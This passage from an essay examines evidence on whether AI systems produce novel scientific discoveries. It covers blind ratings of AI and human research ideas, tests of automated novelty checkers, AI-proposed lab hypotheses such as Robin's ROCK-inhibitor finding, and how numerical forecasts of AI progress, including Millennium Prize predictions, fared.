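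It is also harder to tell whether a hypothesis is new than whether a mathematical result is. An open problem in mathematics has an exact statement that people can search for, yet experts overlooked published solutions to several Erdős problems. The suggestion that a drug might help with a disease could appear in one sentence of a paper about something else, and a judge who hasn't read that paper will think the suggestion is new.

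### Rating ideas before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research ideas from people and from a language model in a large blind trial. They limited the trial to one part of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text: new ways of prompting a language model, which one person can study with little computing power. Forty-nine researchers each had ten days to write up an idea on one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. Each earned $300, and the five with the best ideas earned another $1,000.

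For every human idea, the team produced an AI idea on the same topic. Their system, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and ran a tournament in which the model compared the rest in pairs. Si also picked the best AI ideas by hand to form a third group. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, expert judges did no better than chance at telling the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones.

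Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, and the difference was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were not significant in any of these tests.

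The people's ideas were probably not their best. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. Only about 200 of the model's 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct.

The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them at random into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The second half agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If the first half were always right, and the second half equally accurate on good and bad ideas, a favourable verdict from the second half would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, enough to raise the probability that an idea is good from 20% to 24%.

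Reviewers can judge an idea better once someone has tried it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 human ideas from the first study. The team assigned the ideas at random within each person's preferred topics and did not reveal where they came from. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the results blind.

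| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, which erased the AI's lead and left its ideas lower on every measure. But with only 43 projects, none of the final differences was significant when the team counted each idea once, so the experiment doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

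Part of the fall came from overly ambitious plans. Six AI proposals called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge a model's output, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions. More importantly, reviewers could now see whether a method worked, whereas before the experiments they had often written that an idea would be exciting if it succeeded.

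The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because carrying out an idea doesn't change whether it had already been proposed. Reviewers with more time to look might find a precedent, but that should have lowered the human ideas' novelty score too, and it hardly moved. Another possibility is that reviewers' novelty scores partly reflect how good an idea seems, so the AI ideas scored lower on novelty once they looked less promising.

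Both experiments used a 2024 model and covered a single kind of research, so they are poor evidence about what current models can propose. The problem with the ratings is more likely to persist with newer models, because it comes from the judges.

### Can software check novelty?

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found that novelty scores are hard to separate from general quality. ICLR, a leading AI conference, asked reviewers in 2022 and 2023 to score novelty separately. Among papers that reviewers agreed were very high or very low in novelty, 93.5% on one novelty question and 97% on the other were accepted if rated high or rejected if rated low.

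One automated checker, RAG-Novelty, seemed to match the reviewers well. It uses a language model to rate a paper in light of related work, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' scores for technical novelty. When Liu and Zhai replaced the information about related work with information retrieved for another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. The ratings evidently depended on the paper's own title and abstract, and hardly at all on earlier work.

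Liu and Zhai avoided human ratings in their benchmark, which first appeared in April 2026. A paper is novel only relative to earlier work, so a sensible novelty score should move in a predictable direction when someone alters the collection of earlier work. Under their first three axioms, the score should fall as the collection covers more of the paper's content, rise as the collection becomes less relevant, and fall as the collection becomes more recent.

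Researchers tested ten systems that score a paper's novelty, using papers from ten areas of AI research. A simple measure of a paper's distance from the most similar earlier paper fell every time they added an exact copy of the paper to the earlier work, and 99% of the time when they added a paraphrase. When they scattered a quarter of the paper's claims among several earlier papers, the score fell in only 66% of cases. The judge from the AI Scientist, an automated research system, gave a lower score for 70% of exact copies, and RAG-Novelty did so for 28%. No system reliably gave a paper a lower score when comparing it with work published after it, although later work often absorbs a paper's ideas.

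Liu and Zhai also collected 197 real disputes in which a reviewer named an earlier paper that had anticipated a new one. Adding the named paper lowered the distance measure in just 25% of them. Software can thus catch copying, but it is much worse at recognising an old idea in a new setting. (Scattered claims are a difficult case for people too, because putting them together can itself be a contribution, as Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis was.)

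Automated research systems use novelty checks to decide which ideas to pursue, so a check that rejects too much could discard a discovery before anyone tests it. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (October 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured both wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals. They disguised 95 recent papers in four ways each, which gave 380 proposals that a checker with access to the originals should reject. To get ideas that a checker should approve, they had a model generate candidates and kept 400 that human researchers later published, at least in part.

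| Checker | Disguised copies rejected, of 380 | Still rejected after removal of the original | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check from Si and colleagues' idea generator | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check in the first row rejected almost everything, and ScholarEval, at its default setting, rejected nothing. ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own system, breaks a proposal into two or three claims, looks for earlier papers that cover each one, and has a language model judge the comparison. CoI-Agent did about as well as ClaimNov once the team accounted for many test items coming from the same papers.

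In testing, the novelty checker ClaimNov passed 98.5% of new ideas and 3.4% of disguised copies of existing papers, a likelihood ratio of about 29. However, the team had given it a list of at most 20 papers that included the original, which in real use somebody would have to find first. If the search missed the original half the time, about half of the copies would pass and the ratio would fall to about 2. The test also covered only AI research, and the same model disguised the papers and gave the verdicts.

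AI reviewers cannot easily replace experts in judging novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do.

### New predictions are harder to confirm

An idea can be new because other researchers had good reason to avoid it. Jansen and colleagues studied the trade-off between novelty and truth using Theorizer, a system that read 13,744 papers on AI and proposed 2,856 theories, most with one or two general laws. They asked for accurate theories in some runs and novel ones in others. Then they searched papers from the following six months for experiments that happened to test the theories' predictions.

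| What the team asked for | Laws that any later paper tested | Tested predictions that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from the model's memory | 45% | 88% |
| Accuracy, with papers to read | 51% | 90% |
| Novelty, from the model's memory | 4% | 34% |
| Novelty, with papers to read | 16% | 61% |

The novel laws did worse when tested, but few were tested, so the 34% success rate is based on only 34 laws. The model was also overconfident, putting the chance that its novel laws were true at 67% to 76%. Language models made all these judgements, and researchers often don't publish failed experiments, so the true success rates may be lower.

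Forecasters who wait for later papers to confirm AI's ideas will see the conventional ones confirmed first. In the summer of 2026, a rise in confirmed predictions could have meant merely that AI had become better at guessing what researchers were about to find anyway.

### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

In a few cases, scientists have gone straight from an AI's suggestion to a lab experiment. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, which uses several copies of a language model to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. A scientist sets the goal and can step in at any point.

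The team reports three laboratory tests. For acute myeloid leukaemia, the system proposed new uses for existing drugs, alone and in combination. Experts reviewed the list, and some of the treatments then killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses relevant to patients. For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, the system proposed targets for treatment, and the team found signs of reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. The third test was the Imperial College question about genes that move between bacteria, which researchers there had already answered but not published.

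Experts took part in all three. The framework in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) would let Google claim that its system generated candidates that received laboratory support in expert-guided settings. That is a useful achievement, but it leaves open how much the experts' selection contributed and whether the candidates were new.

The Imperial case looks less surprising given the team's earlier work. The researchers wanted to know how one family of mobile DNA had spread to so many species of bacteria. The co-scientist proposed that the DNA takes tails from various phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and uses them to enter new hosts. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the team had already published a paper about this DNA taking phage tails, and that the co-scientist had been given that paper. José Penadés, one of the team's leaders, told the magazine that all the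 pieces were in print and that the co-scientist had put them together. In the same article, a biotechnology researcher said the liver drugs were already well known to reduce scarring.

According to Penadés, the answer was a new combination of known findings. The researchers knew the same findings but had at first assumed the DNA was more limited than it was, so the combination was not obvious. But the co-scientist started with a well-chosen question and the right paper.

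Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, has a more complete public record. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms of the disease and chose to target one in which cells at the back of the eye lose some of their ability to engulf and clear debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and ranked 30 existing drugs that might restore this ability.

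The scientists tested the top five candidates. One of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased the cells' uptake of test beads. Robin analysed the data and suggested further drugs and a follow-up experiment on gene activity. The scientists tested ten of these drugs, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to decide which cells and signals to count, and those choices can change the result. Both analyses found an improvement, but a fourfold disagreement about its size would be very unlikely with a machine-checked proof. Nobody had yet tried the drug on patients with the disease.

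Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose ROCK blockers for dry macular degeneration for their effect on clearing debris. They also report that others had suggested such drugs for the wet form of the disease, and that one paper Robin read had shown Y-27632 improving debris clearing in human eye cells that were poor at it. So Robin applied a known effect to a disease in which it might help, and then found a stronger drug of the same type. This is at most a new combination, and a fairly short step from the earlier paper.

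Robin's record includes the number of candidates tested, 15 over two rounds, which few company announcements provide. A rival group could give a newer model the same disease and papers and see whether it proposes something further from the literature.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists another AI-assisted project that has progressed further towards clinical use, a drug programme that reached phase 2 trials after AI identified the protein TNIK as a target. A successful trial would be strong evidence for the treatment but little evidence that the discovery was unusually novel, because researchers have found new disease targets many times without AI.

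As for higher grades, King wrote in August 2026 that existing systems rarely invent new experimental technologies or rebuild the concepts they work with. He also warns against treating autonomy as a substitute for novelty. On his scale from 0 to 5, Robin seems to belong at level 2, where a system proposes hypotheses and experiments but people repeatedly select, approve and pass on information. By 2009, Adam, a robot that King's team built to study yeast genes, was choosing experiments, running them and revising its hypotheses without help, but only within a narrow area that people had laid out.

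The laboratory sciences thus had no clear equivalent of the Unique Games proof. The lack of one is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because a biological idea that one of them proposed in October would probably still have been in laboratory testing in December.

### What a million papers show

Case reports are few and hand-picked, so some researchers have looked for a change across science. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed 1,127,716 papers from 2004 to 2024. They used keywords and language models to find about 700,000 that used AI in the research itself, and compared them with a random sample of papers that did not.

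Ding and colleagues used two measures of novelty, similar to those of Uzzi's and Arts's teams. A paper had an unusual combination if its mix of cited journals was among the rarest tenth in its field, and it had a new term if it introduced a phrase that at least one later paper reused. They then adjusted for field, year, number of authors and other differences.

| Compared with papers that did not use AI | Unusual combination | New term |
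|---|---|---|
| All papers that used AI | +16.1 points | +5.0 points |
| Applied an existing AI model | +19.1 points | +2.3 points |
| Adapted an AI model to the problem | +12.0 points | +10.2 points |
| Developed AI methods | +10.3 points | +7.3 points |

These differences are in percentage points. Papers that used AI were also 8.9 points more likely to be among the most cited after three years.

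The largest figure is the weakest evidence of new discoveries, because the spread of AI to more fields would produce the same signal even if AI only sped up routine work. A biologist who uses image-recognition software to count cells will cite both biology and computer science, and will score well for unusual combinations even if the counting is routine. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect, perhaps most of it.

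New terms are a better sign, since applying an off-the-shelf model rarely requires one. But before the adjustments, papers that used AI were less likely to introduce a new term (20.6% against 22.4%), so the direction of the result depends on how one corrects for factors such as abstract length. A new term may also just be the name of the adapted model.

These papers mostly describe people using machine learning as a tool, and the data end in 2024, well before the first important proofs by AI. The study is therefore more useful as a baseline for later years than as an assessment of current systems. If the share of new terms rose sharply in papers from 2026 and 2027, especially in fields that had long used AI, the mixing of citations from two fields would not explain the rise.

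Other studies point towards narrower research. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 Nature paper by Hao and others, which found that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, but the range of topics they study as a group shrinks. They also cite evidence that grant proposals written with AI's help were less distinctive than others but more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Both findings are consistent with AI speeding up work on questions that are already popular.

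### A result that people wanted to believe

In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to show that AI was increasing scientific discovery. It described a large US company that gave an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, with teams randomly assigned to start earlier or later. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

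The paper also reported greater novelty on three measures: the new materials had less familiar structures, more of the prototypes were new product lines, and the patents used more new technical terms, which Toner-Rodgers called "a leading indicator of transformative technologies". A randomised trial in a real laboratory, showing gains in both volume and originality, was almost exactly the evidence a forecaster would have asked for.

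In May 2025 MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn but did not publish details of its review, citing student privacy. The figures are therefore not evidence either way about AI and materials science.

The result had looked solid because the three measures agreed, but all three relied on data that readers could not examine, from one unnamed company. They were therefore not independent signals in the sense used for likelihood ratios. The randomised design did not solve this problem, because a randomised trial still depends on accurate records. Forecasters can guard against it by checking who else has seen the raw data before considering the size of the effect. This check matters most for results that confirm what many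 people already expect, since those attract the most citations and perhaps the least scrutiny.

### AI research on AI

Experiments in AI research run on computers, so evidence should arrive faster there than in biology. But early automated systems were not very reliable. Jansen and colleagues report that an expert examined the discoveries of one such system, CodeScientist, in 2025, and only 30% passed a code review and a repeat of the experiment. King describes the original AI Scientist's insights as largely incremental and closely tied to the code people had given it.

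The leading companies have much stronger systems, and two of them have released evidence about their own progress. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The evaluation group METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

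More computing power would not easily explain this. When developers keep the same method and add computing C, the part of the loss that training can remove usually shrinks roughly as

removable loss ∝ 1 / C^α

where α is a small constant. For the loss to shrink at seven times the old proportional rate, the yearly growth factor in computing has to be raised to the seventh power. If computing had been growing fourfold a year, for example, it would now have to grow by 4^7, or about 16,000-fold. This is a rough illustration, but the conclusion is hard to avoid. Standard scaling laws would lead one to expect a slowdown, so something about the method or the data probably improved.

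That improvement may not have come from a new idea. Engineers already know many ways to clean data and tune a training run, and AI agents could produce a large gain by trying thousands of small adjustments. That would be a speed-up of routine work, but a single new training method could produce the same curve. A fixed collection of older, human-written code would be a safer test, because recent code written by AI might be easier for another AI to predict.

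The curve also doesn't show who or what made the improvements. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it had in mathematics. That wording suggests the company did not think this had already happened in pretraining.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

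Google DeepMind saw no acceleration from cheap programming labour, which suggests that something else was holding progress back, such as a shortage of computing power or good ideas. A steady trend is also what we would expect if AI had contributed no important new ideas, though a few such ideas could have kept progress from slowing. By late November the company's message had changed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

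The two companies' accounts don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different laboratories and measure different things. A model's ability to predict code can improve quickly while a broad index of capability rises at its usual pace. Google DeepMind attributed its above-trend result to resources. OpenAI's record is the stronger sign that something changed, but it comes with much less information about the cause.

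Either company could narrow down the question by training two models with the same amount of computing, one with methods from 2025 and one with methods from late 2026. The difference in loss would show how much the methods and data had improved. The engineers could then remove the changes one at a time to see which mattered, and publish where each came from. A long list of minor adjustments would point to AI speeding up routine work. If most of the gain came from one or two changes that an AI had proposed and specialists had not seen before, that would be evidence of discovery.

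## How numerical forecasts of AI progress turned out

OpenAI and METR measured progress in pretraining after it had happened. Some forecasters instead predict progress with a number and a date, so anyone can check later how far off they were. They could gain money or reputation by being right, so they had good reason to notice any warning signs of a shift from speeding up work to making discoveries.

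### How people make forecasts and score them

In a survey, the organisers put the same questions to many people at about the same time and usually report the median answer. On a forecasting platform, people can revise their answers whenever they like. Metaculus, a large platform, combines its users' forecasts into a median that takes account of when they made them. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents on the dollar means roughly a 30% chance. Two people can also bet against each other, but an even bet shows only that one of them thinks the chance is above half and the other thinks it is below.

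A common way to score a probability is the Brier score:

score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

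When forecasters predict a date or a test score, they give a range, and the median is the point they think the answer is equally likely to fall above or below. Half of the events a good forecaster predicts should therefore happen before their median dates. An event that happens early does not in itself show that the forecast was wrong, though one far outside the range probably does.

### Forecasts before 2025

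In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four AI benchmarks. *AI forecasting one year in* explains that he recruited professional forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that typically pays them according to their accuracy. On MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much by 2025, but a Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, nearly reaching the 2025 forecast three years early.

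The forecasts for the other three benchmarks were much closer. They were about ten percentage points too low on a test of general knowledge, two points too low on a video benchmark, and four points too high on recognising images altered to fool the model. Steinhardt writes in *AI forecasting two years in* that he and other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress, which led him to start publishing his own forecasts.

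Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where the true value fell in the forecasters' range for the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so there was no sign of bias across all the questions.

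About 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that treated every answer in the allowed range as equally likely. That guess is easy to beat, and the average score was well below the site's usual standard. Prieto found that accuracy didn't fall for forecasts over longer periods or improve for questions with more forecasters. He also warns that some of the measures had little to do with AI, such as one that tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

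People made forecasts and bets about how AI would perform at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, publicly compared their odds that an AI would win gold by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament on long-term risks that 169 people took part in later that year. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The table adds three Metaculus medians, from *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) and *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023).

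| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Christiano | 8% chance of gold by 2025 |
| Early 2022 | Yudkowsky | At least 16% by 2025 |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% by 2025 |
| June–October 2022 | Experts | 8.6% by 2025 |
| February 2025 | Metaculus, 284 forecasters | Gold by an open-source AI: April 2026 |
| 4 July 2025 | Metaculus | Gold by an open-source AI: June 2026 |
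| 4 July 2025 | Metaculus | Gold by a publicly available language model: January 2026 |

AI systems won gold in July 2025, so the first four forecasts score badly, from about 0.71 for Yudkowsky to 0.95 for the superforecasters. But one event is weak evidence about who forecasts better, since the likelihood ratio favouring someone who said 16% over someone who said 8% is only two.

The three Metaculus medians are harder to fault. OpenAI's winning model was not available to the public, so it did not meet the questions' conditions. The contest also takes place only once a year, in July, so a median in the following January suggests that forecasters thought a qualifying gold on the July problems was about as likely as not.

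By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI's scores on MATH and two other benchmarks.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey of forecasts for 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, gives the clearest comparison across several tests. Epoch AI analysed the answers of its 421 forecasters. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually likely to expect fast progress.

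| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

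The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, but many respondents may have answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and the announcement came during that time. O3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered afterwards had far less of the rise left to predict. It also raised the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%, but the median forecast for that benchmark turned out to be too high.

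The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. On the simple S-curve model of test scores, forecasters expected a gain in ability of about 1.1 units, and the actual gain was 2.1. Epoch AI read the forecasters' few dozen explanations and suggests two reasons. Some forecasters assumed the test would be hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores, which might attract unwelcome attention, so they were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what AI could do.

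Several staff members at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, predicted results on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, better than most, and one came 10th out of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But their worst forecasts included those for software engineering and AI research engineering, where they expected too much progress. They may have done well on Cybench because they expected fast progress everywhere, rather than because they knew something about hacking.

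AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 65% that the model autonomy level would do the same, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters.

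The 30% forecast covered two ways a model could reach the high level. It could help an expert develop a novel threat, which involves discovery, or give people with basic training meaningfully better help with a known one, which is closer to speed-up. Many forecasters argued that models would struggle to develop "truly novel threat vectors", and Epoch AI thinks they were right, as far as it knows. But they underestimated how much models could help beginners, and that help was enough to raise the level.

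Outside the tests, some of the forecasts were too low and others too high. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### Forecasts for 2026

The 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey closed in January, and its organisers can't score it until the year ends. But AI progress overtook other forecasts for 2026 within months, or even weeks.

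In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of several hundred experts and superforecasters, to forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. However, the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five.

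The panel's next forecast began to look too low even sooner. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's figure at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

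Expectations for AI's performance on FrontierMath changed quickly. In the white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), only 23% of the experts predicted that AI would saturate the test by the end of 2030. By June 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance that the best score on FrontierMath's main set of problems would pass 80% that year.

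Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 AI Digest survey, made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored the predictions early, on 13 August. AI had managed, or probably managed, three of the easier tasks, including the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad. It had clearly done none of the harder ones, which included organising a wedding and making a short film good enough for a festival.

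The exception was writing a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal could publish, which Cotra had given a 20% chance. She first thought AI had done this because it had recently settled more than a dozen open questions. Others pointed out that it might be unable to explain the results well enough to write the paper itself, so she called the outcome ambiguous. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, and that mathematics was furthest ahead.

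Forecasters have also overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, which described an exceptionally fast path, included numerical predictions for 2025. According to a check discussed on the project's blog, actual progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so even people who follow AI closely can err in either direction.

### When would AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?

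All these forecasts concern tests, company ratings or specified tasks. The closest thing to a forecast of discovery is Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question about the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved when the question opened in October 2024. The table shows how the median date changed, based on copies of the question page and later pages.

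| Date of forecast | Median date | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | October 2039 | – |
| January 2025 | December 2033 | 14 |
| July 2025 | July 2036 | – |
| August 2025 | August 2035 | 18 |
| November 2025 | June 2035 | 20 |
| June 2026 | December 2035 | 17 |

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, nearly ten years before the median date forecast as of July 2025. The median had hardly moved in the meantime, even after AI won Olympiad gold and refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The median is weak evidence of what informed people believed, because there were so few forecasters and some may never have updated their answers.

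It is also too early to call the forecast wrong, because the question requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's staff chose the problems, gave different versions of each to different groups of AI agents and encouraged the groups to try various approaches. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used software to collect the best insights from each group and pass them on.

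No person had to supply a mathematical idea for any of this. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) likewise reports that the mathematicians who coordinated the work did not contribute as experts in the subject. A lenient judge would probably accept that the system worked independently, but a strict one might object because groups shared insights.

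Smithsonian magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster had themselves made significant progress on the problem but had not yet published it. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out.

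The Riemann proof clearly fails the independence test because Alpöge chose the ideas to combine. By early December, no one had reported that either proof had passed peer review, though journals often take a year or more to review an important proof.

If a journal were to publish the Navier–Stokes proof in 2028 and Metaculus accepted that the AI worked independently, the date would be about eight years earlier than the June 2026 median forecast. That forecast would be poor but hardly absurd, because the same forecasters gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030 in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

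### Forecasting the prize instead of the proof

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a looser question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. The question allowed human collaboration, but AI's contribution had to be original and important, and the solution had to be unlikely without it. Alpöge's work with Claude would probably qualify. Experts gave a median probability of 20.4% by 2030, and superforecasters gave 20.5%.

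In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave the problem only a 2% chance of being solved by the end of 2027 but a 40% chance by 2030. It would count as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Someone would therefore have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025 to meet the 2027 deadline. Mayland also notes that the award for the Poincaré proof came about seven years after its publication.

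Mayland's 2% for 2027 will almost certainly earn him an excellent score, even though AI solved the problem in 2026. The 2030 question could also resolve "no". AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute does not consider a computer check of the proof enough and that mathematicians must also understand it. The experts' 20% therefore reflected both the chance that AI would find a proof by 2030 and how fast a committee would act.

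Market rules can distort a forecast even more. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* showed a 38% chance of an award before 2030, but its rules generally exclude disproofs. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result disproves the claim that solutions always stay smooth, so the market could fail to count it even if the Clay Institute paid the prize.

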